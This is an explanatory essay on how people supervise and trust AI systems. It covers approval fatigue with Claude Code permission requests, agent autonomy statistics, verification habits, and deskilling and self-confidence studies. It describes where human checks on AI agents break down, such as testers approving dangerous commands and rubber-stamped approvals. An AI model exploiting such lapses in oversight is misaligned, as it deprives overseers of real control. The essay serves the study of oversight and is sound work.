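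To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

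Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between groups of people, not a change within each person. If the command's timing was random, habit is the most likely explanation. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them, so they had less reason to read carefully than developers working on their own code. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

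In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees with the company that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's other claims, particularly that its automated check resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

Moray's argument applies to these approvals too. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that a user would recognise half of the dangerous ones, and that reading each request takes ten seconds. She would then spend about 56 hours reading for each dangerous command she caught. That is far too long to protect a scratch file, but worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's customer records. If she clicks "approve" without reading, the requests still interrupt her and she gets no protection.

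People supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

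The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily show that users are watching more closely, because users who have turned approval off can object only by interrupting, whereas those who approve every action can object when the agent asks. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also like the agent enough to keep using it, and may have been more willing to leave it alone from the start.

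People also supervised harder work less. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Anthropic used its own model to classify these actions. It could not see any later review, so the true figures may be higher.

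### How unchecked errors leave trust intact

People who don't check a system's output can keep trusting it no matter how many mistakes it makes. Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Distrust can persist in a similar way, since people who don't use a system may not find out how good it is.

A few checks don't necessarily correct this. Suppose the bookkeeper's software gets 30 of 300 invoices wrong. She checks 60 of them, which contain about six errors, and she catches five. If she counts this as five errors in 300, she will conclude that the software is right 98 percent of the time. Checking no longer seems worthwhile at that level of trust, given the costs in the earlier example, so she stops. She then finds no errors, and her trust rises further.

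If she had checked all 300, she would have caught about 24 errors, put the software's reliability at 92 percent and gone on checking. In this example, she gives up checking only if she checks fewer than about 47 percent of the invoices, because she then finds too few errors to keep going, even though the software's error rate is the same in both cases.

She can avoid the trap by comparing the errors she finds with the number of invoices she has checked. Five errors in 60 also gives a reliability of about 92 percent, so she could have learned almost as much from a small random sample as from checking everything. The model of checking omits this benefit because it counts only what a check saves on the invoice being checked. An occasional check can be worthwhile because it helps her estimate the software's reliability, even when it is unlikely to find an error.

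Some errors are discovered later even if the bookkeeper doesn't check the output, for example when the accountant reviews the ledger. Her trust in the software should then fall, provided she learns that the software made the errors. By then she may have posted several more batches.

Even people who do check can be slow to notice that a system has got worse. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Participants first practised with an aid that was right either 75 or 90 percent of the time. Over the next 100 trials they verified its individual judgements and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. In some rounds its reliability had dropped by 5 or 10 percentage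 points without warning, and in others it hadn't changed.

An aid that started at 90 percent had to drop about 4.6 points before people had an even chance of reporting a decline by the end of the 100 trials. For an aid that started at 75 percent, a drop of 2.5 points was enough. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first errors as chance.

Part of the difference comes from false reports, though. According to the fitted model, when reliability hadn't changed, a typical participant would report a decline 31 percent of the time with the 75 percent aid and 9 percent with the better one. When reliability fell by 10 points, they would report it 91 and 94 percent of the time, respectively. A good record therefore seems to make small declines harder to notice, but not large ones.

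### What makes people check more

One way to get people to check is to have them engage with the task before they see the machine's answer. If that answer then differs from their own, they know where to look. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which this approach reduced overreliance but took more effort. Lee and colleagues describe related work by Buçinca and others, in which making people wait for the AI's output reduced overreliance more than giving them simple explanations did.

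The extra time can cancel out the benefit of delegating. If the bookkeeper needs nearly as long to decide on a category as to sort the invoice, she might as well sort it herself. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) also points out that people rate such interfaces as less useful than faster ones. People may therefore turn them off when they can. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission requests.

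People accept explanations more easily, but explanations don't reliably lead them to check the output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance, and in some experiments they have increased reliance whether or not the AI was right. A plausible explanation can raise a person's trust in an answer without helping her spot errors in it.

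Making verification easier is more promising, because people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to check. In the bookkeeper's example, cutting the time for a check from 3 seconds to 1 makes checking worthwhile even if she believes the software is right 98 percent of the time. *Usable Is Not Enough* found that users of a tool for reviewing research literature were somewhat more willing to accept its output unverified if they expected to save more time (correlation 0.30).

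Chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* most often said they would feel confident without double-checking if the chatbot gave its sources. Links make checking easier for people who open them, but for everyone else they may only make the answer look more trustworthy.

Showing an AI's uncertainty can also help or hinder people in deciding when to check its output. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded participants' link clicks and web searches while they used a language model to make decisions. When the display marked uncertainty about the relations within an answer, people reported relying more on the AI and verified less. When it marked uncertainty about the answer as a whole, people checked outside sources more when the model was wrong than when it was right.

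People who know where a system tends to fail can also check more effectively without checking more often. Suppose the bookkeeper's software is right on 99 percent of 270 printed invoices but only 80 percent of 30 handwritten ones. If she knows only its overall reliability, about 97 percent, she will check nothing, given the earlier time figures. If she knows the rate for each type, she will check the handwritten invoices, where each 3-second check saves an average of 16 seconds, and skip the printed ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites work in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people verify its errors in three domains.

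Without such guidance, people tend to look harder only after they notice something odd. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study of 22 professional analysts, who began by checking what the AI had done and, once something looked off, examined whether the results made sense. This saves effort, but it can miss errors that make the results look good. The professionals whose coding agent built a meaningless model had little reason to investigate, because the model seemed accurate.

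Short periods of manual work could help people keep their ability to recognise errors. Lee and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need when something unusual happens. However, work is slower and perhaps less accurate during these manual periods.

Suppose the bookkeeper gets 85 percent of invoices right by hand and the software gets 90 percent. If she sorts 30 of the 300 herself, she should expect to make one or two more errors than the software would have made on them. If that practice raises her chance of catching the software's mistakes from 50 to 60 percent, she will catch about three more of the 27 errors in the other 270, but only if she checks them all.

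## How relying on a machine changes confidence in oneself

Practising by hand can keep a bookkeeper able to spot the software's mistakes, but she also needs to know how good she still is. Using the software can change her ability, her opinion of that ability, or both. She may get worse at sorting invoices because she seldom does it. She may see a clean ledger and think better of her own bookkeeping, although the software did most of the work. If the software displays how sure it is of each category, she may also become surer of herself.

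Each of these changes affects the gap between a user's trust in the software and her self-confidence differently. When she takes credit for the software's work, her self-confidence rises and the gap narrows. The certainty the software displays can raise or lower her self-confidence. If she loses skill without noticing, the gap stays the same but no longer reflects the true difference in skill between her and the software.

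### Choosing advice and receiving it by chance

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, by Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch, reports two experiments on AI advice and confidence. Participants planned a team-building retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after planning each event, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning it themselves and in the AI's information about it. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

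The advice came from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models. The researchers wrote the prompts and saved the answers in advance, so participants could not get better advice by asking better questions. They also secretly removed an important step from each answer.

In the first experiment, 200 Americans chose for each event whether to ask for advice, and they asked 81 percent of the time. People with more confidence in the AI were more likely to ask (a change in log-odds of 1.64 per standard deviation), and people with more confidence in themselves were less likely to (−1.68). Someone with a 50 percent chance of asking would have an 84 percent chance if her confidence in the AI rose by one standard deviation, and a 16 percent chance if her self-confidence rose by that much instead. The two beliefs had almost equal weight, as the simple rule assumes, although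 a standard deviation may cover more points on one scale than on the other.

Among people who started with average self-confidence, those who declined the AI's advice ended up 0.19 standard deviations more confident in themselves than those who asked for it. Confidence in the AI was 0.44 standard deviations higher among people who had asked.

Because people chose whether to ask for help, the results can't establish that turning it down builds self-confidence or that accepting it builds trust, though they seem to suggest both. Someone who turned down advice on planning a dinner party may have hosted dozens of them, in which case her plan would have gone well anyway. A single rating taken beforehand can't fully account for that experience.

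In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to two groups. One group of 146 received advice for the second and third events, while the other 154 people planned every event alone. Random assignment should have made the groups alike in planning skill and in their opinion of AI, apart from chance differences, so any larger difference afterwards would come from the advice.

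Advice again raised confidence in the AI, by 0.24 standard deviations (standard error 0.06). But for people who started with average self-confidence, the advice made no difference to their self-confidence afterwards (p = .999). So working without the AI does not by itself explain why people who declined it in the first experiment were more self-confident. Either declining itself mattered, or the people who declined were different to begin with.

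### Did advice raise self-confidence?

Colombatto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that advice raises self-confidence. They point out that people's ratings before and after the task were less closely related in the group that got advice (slope of 0.68, versus 0.79 in the other group, p = .042).

These slopes imply that advice made someone who started one standard deviation below average 0.11 standard deviations more confident than they would have been without it, and someone who started one standard deviation above average 0.11 standard deviations less confident. Advice moved both towards the middle rather than raising self-confidence in general.

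Even this result is uncertain. The researchers planned to recruit 200 people and add another 100 if the evidence was inconclusive, which it was. They set this rule in advance, but analysing the data twice still raises the risk of a false positive. The p-value of .042 is close enough to .05 that correcting for this could make the result non-significant.

People's confidence in the AI showed the same pattern, which bears on whether small differences in initial trust persist. Advice raised that confidence by 0.38 standard deviations among people who started one standard deviation below average, but by 0.10 among those who started one above. Two people who began one standard deviation apart would end up 0.60 apart if both saw the AI's work and 0.74 apart if neither did (p = .028, with the same reservation about analysing the data twice).

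Lee and See's loop predicts that doubters who have to look at a machine's work will catch up, as Joan would if her employer switched on the controller. In this study they caught up slightly, with no clear sign that this lasted. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, advice had no statistically significant effect on either kind of confidence. Two plans for other kinds of events may have been too little experience to change anyone's general opinion.

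Colombatto and colleagues offer two explanations for why people who declined advice became more confident in themselves. These people may have learned that they could manage alone, or they may have wanted to justify their choice. The researchers think the lack of a lasting effect fits the second explanation. However, they tested for one only in the second experiment, where nobody had a choice to justify.

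If turning down an AI's advice once makes a person more self-confident, she becomes more likely to turn it down again, and this could become a habit. Two similar people could then come to rely on the AI to different degrees because their self-confidence changed differently, even if their trust in the AI stayed the same.

### The missing step

In the first experiment, the step the researchers had removed appeared in 15 percent of plans by people who had asked for advice and 30 percent of plans by people who hadn't. In the second, the researchers removed three steps from each answer. People with advice included 18 percent of these steps, and people without it included 25 percent. The second comparison is fairer because the researchers assigned people at random, and it suggests that advice made people about a quarter less likely to include a missing step.

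Their plans were still more complete overall. People with advice in the second experiment covered 55.5 percent of the steps in a model answer, and people without it covered 43.5 percent. The AI gave them more ideas than it cost them. (GPT-4 also scored the plans, and may have made mistakes.)

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people did not check the advice thoroughly. Many did copy it. In the first experiment, 53 percent of plans written with advice scored above 80 percent for similarity to it. But a person can check a plan carefully and still not notice that steps are missing. People who planned alone didn't think of three quarters of the missing steps, so many of those with advice would probably have left them out too.

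In the second experiment, more self-confident people included more of the missing steps. This was equally true of people who never saw any advice, so their self-confidence probably reflected skill at planning rather than closer checking of the AI. Confidence in the AI made no difference to how many of the steps people included.

### Judging a score achieved with an AI

People may also misjudge how well they did with a machine's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. They got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier group of 3,543 people had averaged 9.5 without AI.

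The researchers ran a second study with 452 people to test whether promising a bonus for close estimates would help them judge themselves better. This time, the researchers also included their own group that worked without AI.

| | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

People overestimated themselves by almost the same amount with or without the AI. The AI raised both their scores and their estimates, so this comparison gives no evidence that using it made them more overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues estimated a larger upward bias with AI in their first study, but they did so by comparing their participants with the earlier group.

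The comparison in the second study also has a weakness. Each group started with 250 people, but the researchers excluded 43 from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly. This could have made the group without AI look more careful than it was.

The same numbers look worse for AI users if we count mistakes, because they underestimated their mistakes by a larger proportion. People with AI got 6.7 problems wrong and thought they had got 2.9 wrong, or 43 percent of the actual number. People without AI got 10.3 wrong and thought they had got 6.4 wrong, or 62 percent. This matters because someone deciding whether to check her work needs to know how many errors remain.

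Participants in the first study also had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. On average, they were 82 percent confident in their correct answers and 77 percent confident in their wrong ones. Of the participants, 59 percent described relying heavily on the AI, often pasting in the question and accepting its answer.

Working on twenty problems with ChatGPT did not change people's opinion of their own ability, so these results don't show that they mistook the AI's ability for their own. Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many problems they would solve without AI, and the average answer was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 afterwards. Participants probably overrated their ability, since the earlier group averaged 9.5.

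Participants did come to trust the AI more. Beforehand, they expected it to solve 16.5 problems by itself, and afterwards they thought it would have solved 17.7. It actually averaged 13.7. The gap between trust and self-confidence grew from about 4.9 problems to 6.1, entirely because trust increased. The size of the increase is uncertain because the answers vary so much that some people must have given numbers above 20.

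Other studies have found that people do take credit for what a machine gives them. Colombatto and colleagues cite experiments in which searching the internet made people more confident in their own knowledge. People may also blame themselves when a machine does badly. Li and colleagues write that Chong and colleagues found self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy got worse. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. A person who thinks she did well with ChatGPT may answer differently when asked how she would do without it.

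*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI weakens the evidence people normally use to judge themselves. Without tools, the quality of people's work depends closely on their competence. With an AI, a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the work no longer reveals much about whoever handed it in. For example, a bookkeeper who uses AI to keep her ledger clean can't tell from the ledger whether she still knows the tax codes.

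### Picking up the AI's confidence

Li and colleagues tested whether an AI's displayed confidence changes people's confidence in themselves. Their 270 participants predicted people's incomes in three rounds of 40. They worked alone in the first round, with an AI in the second and alone again in the third, rating their confidence throughout. The AI acted as an adviser for some participants, as an equal partner for others and as the decision maker under their supervision for the rest. About half the conditions gave immediate feedback on whether decisions were right, and the rest gave none.

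People's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence in the second round, and some of this shift remained in the third, when they worked without the AI. Feedback reduced the shift, perhaps because people who could see their own results needed other cues less. In earlier experiments that Li and colleagues cite, people who made decisions together also converged in confidence, and the effect could persist when they later worked alone.

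In Colombatto's experiment, by contrast, advice had no detectable effect on self-confidence at the next event. Li's participants had 40 cases with the AI instead of two, all involving the same kind of task, so they had more opportunity to change their level of confidence and more reason to keep the new one.

Picking up an AI's confidence can make a person better or worse calibrated. Suppose someone predicts incomes correctly 70 percent of the time but is 80 percent confident on average. If the AI is 70 percent confident and she moves halfway towards it, her confidence falls to 75 percent and her calibration improves. If the AI is 90 percent confident, the same shift raises her confidence to 85 percent and her calibration gets worse, though her skill is the same in both cases.

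If her trust in the AI matches the confidence it expresses, moving her self-confidence towards that level always narrows the gap between her trust and her self-confidence. With the confident AI, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, which makes her less inclined to delegate. With the less confident one, it goes from −10 to −5, which makes her more inclined to delegate. In both cases, comparing her trust with her self-confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether she or the AI is more accurate.

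### Skills that people fail to learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to write two features using Trio, a Python programming library that none of them knew. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) compared 52 developers, most of them junior, with and without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic describes it as 17 percent lower. Developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

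The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when checking an AI's work. Developers without AI ran into more errors while programming, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors taught them how to debug.

How developers used the AI seemed to matter. Twelve let it write or debug most of the code, and these groups averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz. Another twelve asked it to explain things, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and these groups averaged at least 65 percent, about the same as developers without AI. But developers chose how to use it, and those who were curious or already skilled may have asked more questions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the way they used it caused the difference.

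The experiment tested whether people learned something new in about an hour, so it can't show that experienced workers lose skills they already have. The quiz also came immediately after the task, and the difference could shrink or grow later. Anthropic expects a larger effect from agents such as Claude Code, which do more of the work than the assistant in the experiment, but it did not test this in the experiment.

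Students who practise with AI show a similar pattern. Fernandes and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bastani and others in which ChatGPT raised students' mathematics performance by 48 percent, but students who had used it did 17 percent worse than a control group in later exams.

Ordinary coursework gives weaker evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to AI. The paper recommends assigning AI use at random where possible and testing people later, without help, on different tasks from those they practised.

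### Losing skill without noticing

Lost skill does less harm if people know about it, because they can practise, ask for help or leave the task to someone else. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with unrestricted AI access later did worse in an unaided exam and did not recognise it. It also cites a more general finding that learners overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test.

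Anthropic's account of the programming experiment includes no measure of self-confidence, so we don't know whether the developers with AI realised how little they had learned. A single question before the quiz about how many answers they expected to get right would have shown whether they did.

People may not notice that they are forgetting what they leave to a machine. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor themselves. A bookkeeper who gets stuck on a foreign tax code learns that she has forgotten it, but if the software fills in the code before she tries, she doesn't find out.

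People may also practise less than they think. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33 percent of tasks, but people actually used it for 47 percent. On easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 percent. Some of these were as simple as adding 27 and 56, and the study found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. The study did not measure skill, so it is only an inference that people who underestimate their AI use also overestimate how much they practise.

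### Modelling trust and self-confidence together

Many models of trust omit self-confidence. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), for example, estimates a person's trust from the robot's record of successes and failures, with failures usually counting for more. Such a model can't represent someone whose trust in the robot stays the same while her self-confidence falls.

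Gao and Lee's model includes both trust and self-confidence but updates each from its own evidence. In a coupled model, one belief can directly affect how the other changes.

Katherine Williams, Madeleine Yuh and Neera Jain developed a coupled model at Purdue University that treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states, as the Purdue thesis described earlier does.

An example with invented numbers shows how trust in a machine can affect changes in self-confidence. Suppose that trust and self-confidence are each either high or low, and that two people with low self-confidence work with the same machine. One trusts the machine and gives it most of the credit for each good joint result, so her self-confidence has only a 5 percent chance of becoming high each time. The other doubts the machine and credits herself, so her chance is 20 percent each time. After five good results, the chance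 that self-confidence has become high is 23 percent for the first person and 67 percent for the second.

The two users have seen the same results, but the one who doubts the machine is now much more likely to prefer working by hand. Her lower trust has left her more self-confident than the other user, and both make her less likely to delegate. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to vary people's trust in the machine at random and then measure their self-confidence after identical joint results.

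### How unnoticed skill loss affects checking

The checking model from the previous section shows why losing skill without losing self-confidence is especially risky. Suppose the bookkeeper's software sorts 95 percent of invoices correctly, which leaves 15 errors in a batch of 300. She checks all 300 invoices and catches 80 percent of the errors, or 12. If checking and correcting take as long as before, each check takes 3 seconds and saves her an average of 4 seconds of later correction.

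After a year of little practice, she catches only 40 percent of the errors but still believes she catches 80 percent. She now finds 6 errors in a batch, so she estimates that it contained only 7.5 and concludes that the software's accuracy has improved to 97.5 percent.

| | Her belief | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors she catches | 80% | 40% |
| Errors in 300 invoices | 7.5 | 15 |
| Software's accuracy | 97.5% | 95% |
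| Average saving from her check | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |

The operator's trust in the machine has risen because her own skill at the task has declined. The gap between her trust in the machine and her self-confidence has also widened, so she is more likely to delegate and will get even less practice.

She also stops checking, because her checks now take more time than they save. She wrongly thinks this is because there are too few errors for anyone's checks to be worth the time, so she doesn't ask a colleague to take over. It would be worth asking one who still catches 80 percent of errors, since he would save 4 seconds per check.

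If she knew her skill had fallen, she would realise that if she finds 6 errors at a 40 percent catch rate, the batch still contains about 15. Her trust in the machine would stay at 95 percent, and she would have a reason to ask for help. Lower self-confidence might also make her delegate more, but at least she would not count on her own checks to make delegation safe.

If taking credit for the software's work made her overrate her ability to catch errors, she would again mistake a small number of discovered errors for a sign that the software was reliable. Taking credit could also lead her to take back invoices that she sorts less accurately than the software does. Picking up the software's displayed certainty could make her stop checking sooner, because she would feel sure of each category before looking for a mistake.

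Experiments support only parts of this account. Randomized studies have shown that AI help can reduce what people learn, and that seeing an AI's advice can raise their trust in it, at least briefly. The evidence that people fail to notice their lost skill comes mainly from students. No study described here has followed workers long enough to see whether their skill falls, their self-confidence stays the same and their trust in the AI then rises because they miss more of its errors.

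An employer could test for this without a long study. A colleague could slip 20 misfiled invoices into a batch and have the bookkeeper guess, before checking it, how many of them she would find. The number she found would show how good she still is at catching errors, and her guess would show how good she thinks she is.
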